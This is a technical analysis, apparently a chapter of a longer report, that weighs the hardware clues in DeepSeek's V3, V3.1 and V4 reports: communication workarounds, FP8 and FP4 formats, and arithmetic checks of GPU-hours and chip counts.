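Labs often use tensor parallelism to fit a large model into memory. During training, DeepSeek saved memory in other ways, such as recomputing some intermediate results instead of storing them and keeping a running average of the weights in CPU memory. It did use tensor parallelism for attention when serving the finished model to users, over groups of four H800s, so the H800 makes the method slower but doesn't rule it out.

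Tensor parallelism also has drawbacks unrelated to NVLink. The developers of vLLM, a program for running language models, judged it a poor fit for DeepSeek's form of attention even on H200s, whose NVLink is as fast as the H100's. With this attention, tensor parallelism wastes memory because each GPU has to keep its own copy of some matrices. The developers' advice was about running a model for users, where memory matters differently than in training, so it only partly explains DeepSeek's choice.

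### Thompson's argument

Ben Thompson argued in his newsletter, Stratechery, on 27 January 2025 that many of V3's innovations exist to overcome the H800's limited bandwidth. His main example was the 20 SMs that DeepSeek set aside for communication. He thought this was impossible to do in CUDA, so the engineers had to use the lower-level PTX, and he called the result a level of optimisation that "only makes sense if you are using H800s". With H100s, he wrote, DeepSeek would probably have trained on a larger cluster with far fewer optimisations, because that would have been easier. He added that American labs had spent little time on optimisation because they could keep buying better chips from Nvidia.

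Thompson got two details wrong. He wrote that the H800 has less memory bandwidth than the H100, but the relevant difference is in the links between chips. He also connected PTX with reserving the SMs, whereas DeepSeek mentioned it as a way to protect the shared cache. Neither mistake weakens his argument much, because writing PTX is hard whatever its purpose.

The larger problem is that Thompson did not distinguish NVLink from InfiniBand. V3's experts are spread over eight servers, so its traffic has to cross InfiniBand whichever GPU is used, and InfiniBand is slower than NVLink on both the H800 and the H100. A lab training the same model on 2,048 H100s would have had the same 1:1 ratio of calculation to communication and the same reason to work around it. Of the workarounds in the report, only the absence of tensor parallelism is mainly due to slow NVLink.

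Thompson could reply that a lab with H100s would have designed a different model. With NVLink nine times as fast as InfiniBand, it might have put each layer's experts in fewer servers. The American research group Nous Research kept all of a layer's experts inside one server when it used B200s, although its model had only 30 billion weights and V3 has 671 billion. V3's layout is therefore still some evidence about DeepSeek's hardware, but that is a much weaker claim than saying the design makes sense only on H800s.

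DeepSeek's history suggests that, even with better chips, it would not have taken the easy approach as the American labs did. His comparison with those labs also assumes that it would have.

### An older habit

*Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes the cluster of 10,000 A100s that DeepSeek and High-Flyer built in 2021. Export rules did not yet restrict the A100, so the engineers could have bought Nvidia's standard servers, in which NVLink joins all eight GPUs and nine network cards connect the server to the rest of the cluster. They instead bought a cheaper version of the A100 that plugs into an ordinary server slot, and gave each server a single 200-gigabit-per-second network card. Eight GPUs therefore shared 25 gigabytes a second, about three each. The GPUs had no NVLink at first, but the engineers later added bridges that joined them in pairs.

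The cluster cost about half as much as one built from Nvidia's servers and needed 122 network switches instead of 1,320. Each GPU did matrix multiplication at about 83 per cent of the speed of Nvidia's standard version.

An and colleagues then wrote software to make up for the weak links. A library called HFReduce adds up the GPUs' corrections on the servers' CPUs, so that the GPUs can keep calculating. In their tests it moved between 6.3 and 8.1 gigabytes a second between servers, compared with 1.6 to 4.8 for Nvidia's standard library. They also assigned each of the eight GPUs in a server to a different copy of the model, so that the GPUs sent their data at different times instead of competing for one network card. Several dozen in-house developers did this work, and An and colleagues say they cost a fraction of the price of thousands of GPU servers.

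DeepSeek later described the same approach for V3, overlapping communication with computation and using engineers' time to save on equipment. Nine of the fifteen engineers who co-wrote the 2025 paper on V3's hardware had also co-written the Fire-Flyer paper. Before V3 appeared, the team was planning a new cluster around the traffic that MoE models create.

With Fire-Flyer in 2021, DeepSeek also had weak links and wrote software to work around them, but it had chosen those links to save money, which Thompson's account leaves out. A team with that habit is more likely than most to write elaborate communication code for H100s, especially if it has only a few thousand and wants to use them fully. Fire-Flyer doesn't show, however, that DeepSeek would have written exactly the same code for H100s.

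### The same code on faster chips

DeepSeek released its communication code as a library, *DeepEP*, which includes routines for forwarding between InfiniBand and NVLink and lets the user set the number of SMs. Engineers outside DeepSeek have since used the code on chips other than the H800.

The developers of SGLang, another program for running language models, tested DeepEP on 96 H100s together with two other DeepSeek tools, one for fast matrix multiplication and one for spreading work evenly over the experts (LMSYS, *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism*, 2025). Prefill, in which the model reads the user's text, is the most relevant part of the test because DeepSeek uses the same two-hop method there as in training. On four servers, the system read up to 3.3 times as much text per second as a version built on tensor parallelism. The team credited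 most of the gain to the faster matrix routines and to overlapping two batches, so that one calculates while the other communicates. This overlap is the same idea as in DualPipe, and it helped on H100s.

The system also came within 5.6 per cent of the speed DeepSeek had published for its own H800s, assuming the experts shared the work perfectly evenly. If NVLink had been slowing the H800s, H100s running much the same code should have been clearly faster. The two teams used different software around that code, so the comparison is rough, but it agrees with the arithmetic above.

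NVIDIA's *Running DeepSeek-R1 Disaggregated with WideEP on H100s* also gives instructions for a similar setup on 104 H100s, and LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026) shows that SGLang still used DeepEP in June 2026, including for DeepSeek V4. Engineers with H100s evidently find the code worth running, but running free code takes much less work than writing it, so this is weaker evidence that they would have developed it themselves. All three cases involve running finished models.

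*Field Notes on Scaling MoE Expert Parallelism with DeepEP* describes how Nous Research added DeepEP to its training software on B200s and found that the default settings did not suit the chip. With 24 SMs for communication, the dispatch reached 218 gigabytes a second on links rated at 900. With 128 SMs, it reached 496. The default settings look like they were chosen for slower links, which fits the H800. They would probably also have been too low for an H100 at full NVLink speed, but the group did not test one.

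Nous Research understated DeepSeek's efficiency by using the wrong chip's maximum bandwidth. It compared DeepEP's published 153 gigabytes a second on the H800 with the H100's maximum of 450, and concluded that DeepSeek had reached only 34 per cent of what its hardware could do. The H800's maximum is 200, so the correct figure is 77 per cent, close to the 80 per cent that DeepSeek reported for V3.

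### How far the clues go

The workarounds are strong evidence that DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia chips in eight-GPU servers connected by InfiniBand. PTX runs only on Nvidia GPUs, and the experts, the routing limit and the two hops all follow the layout of such servers. The workarounds are also fairly good evidence against the H20, which has fast NVLink but limited computing power. An H20 would spend a much smaller share of its time on communication, so giving up 15 per cent of its SMs to communication would be a strange choice.

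They are much less useful for telling the H800 from the H100. According to *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Sequoia Capital's interview (2026 or earlier) with the analyst behind the 50,000-chip estimate, DeepSeek shaped its model's experts for Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes both chips.

In the previous section's invented example, the probability of describing such workarounds was 0.1 for a lab with H100s and 0.6 for a lab with H800s. For DeepSeek, 0.1 is too low, because the InfiniBand bottleneck would also have existed with H100s and the team had a record of solving such problems in software. A probability between 0.2 and 0.3 seems more reasonable, which gives a likelihood ratio between 2 and 3. Most of this evidence comes from the absence of tensor parallelism, and a little from the four-server limit and DeepEP's default settings. Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek had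 about as many H100s as H800s. If a reader therefore starts from even odds, the workarounds raise the probability of the H800 to between 67 and 75 per cent.

This estimate is a judgement, and a reader who trusts DeepSeek's statement that it used H800s will arrive at a higher one. The possibility that the lab wrote one program for both chips, designed around the slower links, lowers the estimate.

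None of the workarounds indicates the number of chips, because DeepSeek could add copies of the model without changing the routing or the schedule. The wiring fits Zhao and colleagues' account that they had designed for a larger cluster. According to their table, a single two-layer network can connect 2,048 GPUs, so DeepSeek probably would not have built eight parallel planes for that number alone.

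## What number formats reveal: FP8, FP4 and INT4

DeepSeek did most of V3's arithmetic in FP8. This mainly saves calculation time and memory, and the H100 runs FP8 just as fast as the H800, so unlike the communication code, it isn't evidence of the H800's slow links. FP8 does help distinguish Hopper chips from older ones. The 4-bit formats of later Chinese models are weaker evidence of a lab's training hardware, because labs often choose them for the chips that will run the finished model.

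### How V3's FP8 training works

DeepSeek used E4M3, the FP8 variant with three mantissa bits. It has eight evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next, so rounding can change a number by up to about 6 per cent. Training makes a huge number of small corrections, and rounding at that precision would erase many of them. DeepSeek therefore used FP8 only where it saves the most time.

Each weight matrix is multiplied three times per training step: to make the prediction, to pass the error back to the previous layer, and to work out how the weights should change. V3's chips did all three multiplications in FP8 and wrote the results in BF16 or FP32, a 32-bit format. Attention, the gating that picks experts, the normalisation steps, and the first and last parts of the model stayed in BF16 or FP32. DeepSeek also kept a master copy of every weight in FP32. At each step, the software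 rounded this copy to FP8, calculated with the rounded version, and applied the update to the master copy. Lyons (2025) explains in *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3* that keeping the master copy prevents tiny updates from being lost to rounding.

The largest number E4M3 can hold is 448 and the smallest above zero is about 0.002. Before rounding, the software multiplies a group of numbers by a scale factor so that the largest one just fits. A single outlier can therefore make the rest of its group inaccurate. If one number is 100,000 times as large as a typical one, the typical numbers shrink to about 0.0045 and round to 0.0039, an error of 13 per cent. If the outlier is 500,000 times as large, they round to zero.

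DeepSeek limited the damage by using small groups. For activations, the numbers that pass between layers, it used one scale factor for every 128 numbers in a token, so a token's 7,168 numbers have 56 factors. For weights, it used one factor per 128-by-128 block. The small groups also let DeepSeek use E4M3 everywhere, whereas earlier FP8 software, including Nvidia's, switched to the wider-ranging E5M2 in the backward pass.

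The other problem was that the H800's matrix circuits, as DeepSeek found, keep only about 14 bits of the running total when they add FP8 products. Each result of a matrix multiplication is a sum of thousands of products, and in a test with random matrices and 4,096 products per sum, the error reached almost 2 per cent. DeepSeek's software therefore moves the partial sum after every 128 products to the chip's general-purpose circuits, which add in FP32. One group of threads does this while another keeps the matrix circuits busy.

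This workaround is the most chip-specific part of V3's number handling. Zhao and colleagues later described the 22-bit register behind it, which has 13 mantissa bits, and attributed the limit to Hopper GPUs in general. A team with only A100s would not have run into this limit. Any engineer with a Hopper chip can check the figures, so they are good evidence that DeepSeek worked on Hopper, but they don't show which Hopper chip it had.

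To test whether FP8 harmed the model, DeepSeek trained two smaller models, of about 16 billion and 230 billion weights, in both FP8 and BF16 on roughly a trillion tokens each. The loss, which measures prediction error, differed by less than 0.25 per cent between the two formats.

### What FP8 saves

An H800 is rated twice as fast in FP8 as in BF16, so the three multiplications can take half the time. FP8 also halves the memory for the activations stored for the backward pass. It saves less memory on weights in training than in running the finished model, because training also keeps an FP32 master copy, which takes four bytes per weight whatever format the chips calculate in. The finished V3 model's weights take about 670 gigabytes in FP8 and 1,340 in BF16.

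FP8 halves calculation time but cuts traffic between chips by a quarter. Only the dispatch to the experts was in FP8, so each number takes three bytes for the round trip instead of four. By the rough figures used above for V3's workarounds, a token needs about 250 microseconds of calculation and 200 on the network, compared with about 500 and 267 in BF16. With FP8, network time is therefore about four-fifths of calculation time instead of about half, so slow links became a bigger share of DeepSeek's problem.

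Zhao and colleagues name two cuts that Nvidia made to the H800, slower NVLink and slower FP64. FP64 is a 64-bit format that scientists use for simulations and that AI training hardly needs, so a language model's technical report would have no reason to mention the one number format that separates the H800 from the H100. Lyons treats FP8 as a way to save computation, separate from the problem of the H800's reduced links.

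FP8 could still be a sign of scarcity. Nvidia's software had supported FP8 training for some time, yet Zhao and colleagues knew of no open large model before V3 that used it. This might suggest that labs with plenty of H100s didn't bother, but closed labs rarely publish their number formats, so outsiders don't know how many of them used it. Scarcity also depends on how many chips a lab has, so a lab with 2,048 H100s would have had just as much reason to double their speed as a lab with 2,048 H800s.

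### What FP8 counts against

DeepSeek and High-Flyer's older cluster consisted of A100s, which have no FP8 circuits. V3's use of FP8 is therefore strong evidence that it was not trained on that cluster. As an invented example, if 20% of labs with Hopper chips and 1% of labs with A100s would train in FP8, the likelihood ratio for Hopper over A100s is 20.

The second probability isn't zero because software can emulate FP8 by rounding each number to FP8 and then calculating in a longer format, though this doesn't make the chip any faster. *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) emulated an even shorter format, training models from scratch with Nvidia's version of FP4 in every layer. It used A800s, the export version of the A100, which have neither FP8 nor FP4 circuits. Emulating FP4 was so slow that the FP4 run used 32 GPUs, compared with 16 for the BF16 baseline.

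Researchers have imitated FP8 on A100s to study the format, but a lab that wants to finish a large training run quickly would not do this. A report of FP8 training is therefore best read together with the lab's stated reason for using it. DeepSeek's reason was speed, which makes sense only on chips with FP8 circuits.

The same argument applies to older Chinese chips, though the evidence is weaker. According to BestHub's *What Is UE8M0 FP8 and Why It’s Boosting China’s Next‑Gen AI Chips*, many Chinese chips in 2025 still used 16-bit formats and INT8, and Huawei was expected to add FP8 to its Ascend line only late that year. That would rule out fast FP8 training on the Ascend 910B and 910C. BestHub also lists chips from Cambricon, Moore Threads, Hygon and others as supporting FP8. But BestHub is a secondary source, and a maker's claim of FP8 support doesn't show that the chip can train a large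 model.

### DeepSeek-V3.1 and the "next-generation domestic chips"

DeepSeek released V3.1 in August 2025 and wrote on WeChat that the model's parameters used "UE8M0 FP8 Scale". It then commented, in the translation given by Geopolitechs' *A Single Sentence From DeepSeek Sends Chinese Chip Stocks Soaring*, "UE8M0 FP8 is designed for the upcoming next-generation domestic chips." More than 2,800 Chinese stocks rose overnight, and the chipmaker Cambricon gained nearly 14 per cent.

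"UE8M0" describes the scale factors. "U" means unsigned, "E8" eight exponent bits and "M0" no mantissa bits, so each factor can only be a power of two. The weights are still in ordinary FP8. Multiplying by a power of two is exact and needs very simple circuits because it changes only a number's exponent. DeepSeek had already used power-of-two scale factors for some of V3's activations.

Nvidia's Blackwell chips also suit this format because they have circuits for microscaling formats, in which small groups of numbers share a scale factor. LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* explains that SGLang's code for running DeepSeek's later V4 on Blackwell also expects UE8M0 factors. Without DeepSeek's comment, an outsider who had the weights could not have told whether DeepSeek was preparing for a Chinese chip or for Nvidia's newest.

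The South China Morning Post reported that DeepSeek had trained V3.1 in the new format, but that the lab had not named a chipmaker or specified whether the chips were for training or running models. DeepSeek probably did not train V3.1 on them, because it said they were not yet on sale. Particle.news' *DeepSeek Releases V3.1, Tunes FP8 Format for Forthcoming Chinese AI Chips* also reports that DeepSeek built V3.1 from a saved copy of V3, so most of the computation behind it took place in V3's original run. Changing the scale factors of finished weights takes little computation in comparison.

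Fortune (2025) took the format as a signal that DeepSeek could withstand US export controls. According to Trivium China's *DeepSeek nudges Chinese chipmakers on FP8 support* (2025), the markets had misunderstood the comment, and the headline suggests that DeepSeek was only encouraging chipmakers to adopt a format it wanted to use. On either reading, V3.1's format is a clue to the chips DeepSeek hoped would run the model, but not evidence that any of them had trained it.

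### Kimi K2 Thinking and INT4

In November 2025 Moonshot, another Chinese lab, released Kimi K2 Thinking, an MoE model with about a trillion weights, and published its experts' weights in INT4. INT4 can represent 16 evenly spaced whole numbers. FP4 has about as many values, but they are closer together near zero.

Moonshot used quantisation-aware training, which rounds the weights to INT4 during training and calculates with the rounded values, so that the model learns to tolerate the rounding. The lab did this in post-training, the stage after the model has learned from its main body of text, and wrote in the model card that INT4 made the model generate text roughly twice as fast.

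Liu Shaowei, a Moonshot engineer, wrote on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, that Moonshot chose INT4 because it worked better than the FP4 formats on chips other than Blackwell. Moonshot had converted only the weights to INT4, and a chip can expand each weight to 16 bits just before multiplying, so it needs no 4-bit circuits. The gain comes from storing and loading fewer bytes.

So the format fits almost any training chip, and Moonshot's explanation is about the chips people would run the model on. It doesn't show that Moonshot itself had no Blackwells, because a lab that publishes its weights has to think about other people's hardware, and most of its users would have had older GPUs. UnemploymentLabs later included Kimi among the models it matched to Blackwell.

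### DeepSeek-V4 and FP4

DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, seems at first to be a much stronger clue. Its experts' weights are in FP4, and Blackwell is the only Nvidia chip discussed here that calculates in FP4 natively.

However, the four versions DeepSeek published are not all in the same format. The table in Hugging Face's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* lists the two base models, which have only been through pre-training, in FP8. The two finished models have their experts in FP4 and most other weights in FP8. So DeepSeek introduced FP4 after pre-training, the stage that uses most of the computing power.

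DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), confirms this. The lab built V4's training software on V3's, and it introduced FP4 in post-training, again through quantisation-aware training. It applied the format to the experts' weights and to one part of attention, the indexer, which decides which earlier passages of a text the model should look at. The procedure for the experts has four steps:

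1. The optimiser keeps a master copy of each weight in FP32.
2. The software rounds the master copy to FP4.
3. It converts the FP4 weights to FP8, and the chip calculates in FP8.
4. It applies the corrections directly to the FP32 master copy.

The conversion in the third step loses nothing, because FP8 has more exponent and mantissa bits than FP4. FP4 uses a separate scale factor for every 32 weights, so one of DeepSeek's FP8 blocks contains 512 of these groups. FP8's wider range can cover the differences between their scale factors if those differences are not too large. DeepSeek checked that V4's weights met this condition, so it could reuse its FP8 training software unchanged. A Hopper chip could do all of this at full speed.

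During post-training, DeepSeek used what it calls native FP4 weights when the model generated its own answers for reinforcement learning. "Native" here describes how the lab stored the weights, so it doesn't show that the lab used Blackwell chips. A chip without FP4 circuits can get the benefits DeepSeek listed, lower memory use and less data to load, by expanding the weights as it reads them. DeepSeek also noted that existing hardware multiplies FP4 by FP8, as V4's experts require, no faster than it multiplies FP8 by FP8. Blackwell's doubled FP4 speed applies when both numbers are in FP4.

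The indexer is a slightly better clue, because DeepSeek multiplies FP4 by FP4 there and could use that doubled speed. It suggests the lab expected at least some of V4's users, or its own servers, to have chips with FP4 circuits. The chips need not be Nvidia's, since DeepSeek also tested some of V4's code on Huawei's Ascend chips.

FP4 saves memory even on chips that can't calculate in it, which gave DeepSeek a good reason to use it. At one byte each, V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion weights would take up 1.6 terabytes, and FP4 nearly halves that. OpenAI had published gpt-oss-120b with FP4 experts in August 2025, which let the model fit on a single H100, a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory and no FP4 circuits.

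LMSYS describes V4's FP4 experts as suited to efficient serving on Blackwell, and its fastest code for them runs only on those chips. But LMSYS also ran V4-Flash, the smaller version, on four H200s, at 240 to 266 tokens a second depending on the length of the text. The same team trained V4-Flash further on 32 GB300s, which are Blackwell chips, using BF16 for training and FP8 for generating answers even though the chips can calculate in FP4. Guessing the chip from the format would have given the wrong answer here, as it would have for *Full-Stack FP4*, which used FP4 on chips that could not calculate in it.

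V4's format is therefore evidence about serving, but only weak evidence about which chips DeepSeek owned, and it does not identify the training chip. The infrastructure, pre-training and post-training sections of DeepSeek's report don't give a chip type or count, although the lab had given both for V3. UnemploymentLabs matched V4 to Blackwell using the random starting values, not the format.

### Which formats can rule out a chip

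A number format is evidence about the training chip when a lab calculates in it throughout pre-training and gains speed by doing so. V3's FP8 meets both conditions, but the formats that made V3.1, K2 Thinking and V4 notable do not, because a lab can introduce them late in training or convert the weights at the end. FP4 pre-training with a measured speedup would be much stronger evidence of Blackwell than anything in V4's report.

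| Format | Chips that support it in hardware | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| FP8 calculation in pre-training (V3) | Hopper, including the H800 and H20; Blackwell; some newer Chinese chips, according to BestHub | The A100, and probably the Ascend 910B and 910C, unless the lab accepted a large loss of speed |
| FP8 weights with UE8M0 scale factors (V3.1) | Blackwell; the unnamed Chinese chips in DeepSeek's comment | No training chip |
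| INT4 weights (K2 Thinking) | None needed, because the chip can expand the weights first | No training chip |
| FP4 weights added in post-training (V4) | Blackwell; older chips can expand the weights to FP8 | No training chip |
| FP4 calculation in pre-training, with a gain in speed (none of these models) | Blackwell | The A100 and all Hopper chips |

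## Checking a stated chip count with arithmetic

Outsiders can check a lab's stated chip count with arithmetic. A model's size and the amount of text it was trained on determine roughly how many calculations the training took, and datasheets give a chip's maximum speed. If the lab reports too few GPU-hours to do that many calculations even at that speed, at least one of its figures is wrong. DeepSeek published everything needed to run this check on V3.

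### How much calculation V3 needed

When the model predicts a token, the chip multiplies each active weight by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per weight. The backward pass consists of two more matrix multiplications of the same size, so it takes another four. This gives a common rule of thumb:

operations = 6 × active weights × tokens

For V3, this is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

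Anyone can check the claim that DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion weights per token. In each of its 58 MoE layers, a token passes through nine experts of about 44 million weights each, so the experts account for 23.0 billion. The dimensions in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* give another 11.4 billion for attention. The other 2.6 billion or so are in the first three layers, which have no experts, and in the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back. DeepSeek also released the weights, so other engineers would soon have noticed a false figure. They can't check the figure of 14.8 trillion training tokens this way.

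The rule of thumb slightly underestimates the work. Attention also compares each token with the tokens before it, and the rule misses these comparisons because they use no weights. Given V3's dimensions and its training texts of 4,096 tokens, they add about 31 billion operations per token. This explains why Zhao and colleagues give 250 billion, while the rule gives 222 billion.

### How hard the chips worked

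DeepSeek reported 2.664 million GPU-hours for pre-training. Dividing the 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by that time gives an average of 343 trillion useful operations a second for each GPU. An H800 can do at most 989 trillion a second in BF16 and 1,979 trillion in FP8, so V3's training used 35 per cent of the BF16 maximum, or 17 per cent of the FP8 maximum.

Labs usually quote utilisation against the BF16 maximum, whatever format they calculate in. On this basis, Zhao and colleagues put V3's utilisation at 39 per cent when they included the attention comparisons that the rule of thumb misses, and at 44 per cent when they also counted comparisons with later tokens, which the model never uses. The 35, 39 and 44 per cent figures all describe the same run at the same speed, so a reader comparing two labs has to know how each one counted operations.

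Published figures for other large models are mostly between 20 and 55 per cent. Google's 2022 PaLM paper reported 21 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 46 per cent for PaLM. Meta reported 38 to 43 per cent for Llama 3 on 8,000 to 16,000 H100s, and ByteDance reported 55 per cent for a test on 12,288 A100s. V3's figure is in the middle of this range.

The rule of thumb gives almost the same result for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as for V3. Meta trained Llama on 15.6 trillion tokens in 30.8 million H100-hours, which works out to 341 trillion operations a second per GPU. Llama took 11.6 times as many GPU-hours as V3 because it needed 11.5 times as many operations. That difference comes almost entirely from the models' active weights, which are publicly stated as 405 billion for Llama and 37 billion for V3. For Llama, at least, this explains the kind of gap in computing power between American labs and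 DeepSeek that led some readers to doubt DeepSeek's figure.

V3 had one advantage over Llama, which is that DeepSeek did most of its matrix multiplication in FP8, potentially twice as fast as the BF16 Meta used. The gain was much smaller in practice. DeepSeek reserved as many as 20 of each GPU's 132 SMs for communication, and Zhao and colleagues' timings show that about two seconds of each 20-second training step were idle time in the pipeline. V3's utilisation is therefore plausible for an MoE model trained in FP8.

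### What the calculation can rule out

A chip's maximum speed sets a minimum for the GPU-hours. At the full BF16 speed, V3's pre-training would have taken 0.92 million GPU-hours. At the full FP8 speed it would have taken 0.46 million, and this is the hard limit. No real run comes close to either, so the published utilisation figures give a more useful range:

| Share of BF16 maximum | GPU-hours for V3 | Days on 2,048 GPUs |
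|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.92 million | 19 |
| 55% | 1.7 million | 34 |
| 35% (DeepSeek's figures) | 2.66 million | 54 |
| 20% | 4.6 million | 94 |

A claim of 300,000 GPU-hours from DeepSeek would have been impossible, and one million would have been hard to believe. The usual suspicion, though, is that the lab used more than it reported, and the table limits how far it could have understated the figure. If the true total were 4.6 million, DeepSeek would have used its chips about as poorly as OpenAI did for GPT-3, which is unlikely but not impossible for the team that wrote DualPipe. A true total of ten million would mean 9 per cent utilisation, and 50,000 chips working on V3 for 54 days would mean 1.4 per cent.

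The calculation also narrows down the type of chip. An A100 could not have averaged 343 trillion operations a second, because its BF16 maximum is 312 trillion and it has no FP8 circuits. If DeepSeek's token count and GPU-hours are right, it did not train V3 on A100s. The H20 is probably too slow as well, because Nvidia cut its calculating speed heavily. The H100 and the H800 are both fast enough, but the calculation can't distinguish between them because they run at the same speed.

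DeepSeek's report describes a smaller run that outsiders can check in the same way. After pre-training, the lab extended V3 to longer texts in two phases of 1,000 steps each, which it reported took 119,000 GPU-hours. The first phase used 1,920 texts of about 32,000 tokens per step, and the second used 480 texts of about 128,000. Each phase therefore processed 63 million tokens per step, for a total of 126 billion. This is less than 1 per cent of the pre-training text, but the run took 4.5 per cent as many GPU-hours as pre-training.

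The work of comparing tokens grows with the length of the text, so by the same estimate as before, V3 needed about 470 billion operations per token in the first phase and 1,200 billion in the second. That makes about 10²³ operations in total, and a utilisation of 25 per cent. This is lower than in pre-training, as expected, because DeepSeek did the attention comparisons in BF16, which runs at half the speed of FP8. An invented figure could easily have failed this test.

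### Few chips for long or many for a short time

GPU-hours are the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours they ran, so different chip counts can give the same total. DeepSeek's 2.664 million GPU-hours could be 2,048 GPUs working for 54 days or 4,096 GPUs working for 27 days. With 50,000 equally fast GPUs, the run would have taken just over two days. So the utilisation test supports DeepSeek's GPU-hour total but doesn't confirm that it used 2,048 GPUs.

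V3's parallel layout limits how many GPUs the run could have used. With 16 pipeline stages and each layer's experts on 64 GPUs, the GPUs come in groups of 16 × 64 = 1,024. A run with this layout could use 1,024, 2,048, 3,072 or 4,096 GPUs, but not 1,500 or exactly 10,000. DeepSeek's stated 2,048 is two groups. This check would catch many carelessly invented numbers, but not a larger multiple of 1,024. It also depends on DeepSeek's own description of the layout, since the released model shows the eight groups of experts but not the 16 pipeline stages.

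V3's knowledge cutoff and publication date give a rough minimum for the number of GPUs. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the cutoff, the date of the newest text V3 learned from, as July 2024. The lab published V3 in late December. If training began only after the lab had collected all the text, it lasted at most about 145 days, and 2.788 million GPU-hours in that time would take at least 800 GPUs. With groups of 1,024, the minimum rises to 1,024. This minimum is not firm, because a lab can start training before it has all its text, and the dates set no maximum.

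Zhao and colleagues' step timings are slightly better evidence against a larger number. Of the 19.9 seconds per step, about 14 are spent on overlapped forward and backward work, which would halve if DeepSeek had twice as many GPUs for the same batch of text. The other six or so, mostly spent filling and draining the pipeline, would stay the same. A step on 4,096 GPUs would therefore take about 13 seconds instead of the ten that perfect scaling would give, and pre-training would take about 3.5 million GPU-hours instead of 2.66 million. DeepSeek could have avoided some of this increase by cutting the text into smaller pieces, so the timings make 2,048 only a little more likely than 4,096.

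These timings also fit the earlier technical report, which says each step processed 15,360 texts of 4,096 tokens. At 19.926 seconds per step, this comes to 272.8 billion tokens a day, the same speed that Zhao and colleagues gave months later. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take about 54 days.

These checks show only that DeepSeek's figures agree with each other; they could still be false. A lab could do the same arithmetic first and invent a GPU-hour figure that passes. It could also reduce two figures by the same proportion. If V3 had really been trained on 29.6 trillion tokens in 5.3 million GPU-hours, halving both would still give a utilisation of 35 per cent. Working out the number of chips separately from the length of the run requires other evidence, such as the traces in released weights that analysts have used to estimate GPU counts for V4 and Kimi K3.

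The figure of 2.664 million GPU-hours also looks calculated rather than measured. DeepSeek wrote that each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours, and 180,000 × 14.8 is exactly 2,664,000. If the lab multiplied its normal rate by the number of tokens, the total leaves out any time the cluster was down. That omission is probably small, because DeepSeek reported that it never had to return to an earlier saved version of the model.

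### What the $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek calculated its best-known figure, $5.576 million, by multiplying the same 2.788 million GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The figure estimates the cost of renting the chips for the final run, and DeepSeek did not pay that sum to anyone. It excludes salaries, the purchase of the cluster and, as the lab stated, earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data.

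The experiments alone must have used a lot of compute. DeepSeek's test of FP8, for example, included two runs of a model with about 230 billion weights, on roughly a trillion tokens each. Zhao and colleagues give 155 billion operations per token for a model of this size, compared with 250 billion for V3. V3 took 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, so at the same speed each run would have taken about 112,000, and the BF16 run was probably slower. This one test would therefore have used at least 8 per cent as many GPU-hours as V3's pre-training. Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek's new form of attention took several months to develop.

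Lyons argued that investors had compared the $5.6 million with figures of a different kind. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, but didn't explain what that included. Lyons pointed out that the heads of American labs benefit from quoting the largest plausible cost, because it impresses investors and discourages competitors, while a self-funded Chinese lab with few chips has the opposite incentive.

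Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, offered a closer comparison in a January 2025 essay. Lyons quoted him as saying that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized model, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. That is several times DeepSeek's $5.6 million, but much closer to it than the budgets of whole companies are.

### How many chips DeepSeek had

In Patel and colleagues' breakdown, about 30,000 of the roughly 50,000 Hopper chips in the fleet were neither H800s nor H100s. These were presumably H20s, since DeepSeek had many on order. The 50,000 doesn't include High-Flyer's 10,000 older A100s. Patel and colleagues estimate total server spending at about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to run the servers.

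Their article gives some supporting evidence. Nvidia had made more than a million chips for the Chinese market in the previous nine months, so enough chips existed. DeepSeek had also advertised jobs promising access to tens of thousands of GPUs without limits on their use. But neither fact establishes the figure of 50,000 or the split between types. For the details, Patel and colleagues referred readers to the Accelerator Model, a data product that SemiAnalysis sells. A reader without it can't tell how much of the estimate comes from sales records, sources or inference, and should treat it as a well-informed guess.

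Alexandr Wang's claim that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s is less credible, since H100s made up only about a fifth of its Hopper chips by Patel and colleagues' count. But US officials said in June 2025 that DeepSeek did have "large volumes" of H100s, obtained after the export rules took effect, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, a Reuters story. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Both statements can be true if the officials meant DeepSeek's whole fleet and Nvidia meant the training run.

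Amodei made that distinction too. He treated the 50,000 Hopper chips as an unconfirmed report, and guessed that such a fleet would be within a factor of two or three of what the major American labs had. He estimated its cost at about a billion dollars and concluded that DeepSeek's total spending as a company was not vastly different from the American labs', which is compatible with the 2,048-chip figure.

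### The R1 figures

*DeepSeek-R1*, as published in *Nature* in September 2025, included compute figures that the January version lacked. DeepSeek reported using 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an earlier version of the model, and for about 80 hours to train R1 itself. Creating some of the training data took another 5,000 GPU-hours. The total was 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

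This sum covers even less than the one for V3, because R1 started from V3's finished weights. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* noted that the $294,000 came on top of about $6 million for the base model. Outsiders can confirm that 512 × 198 is about 101,000, the figure DeepSeek gives for R1-Zero, but this only checks the lab's multiplication. The utilisation test is hard to apply here because the model learns by writing long answers and having them scored. Generating an answer needs no backward pass and uses the chips much less efficiently.

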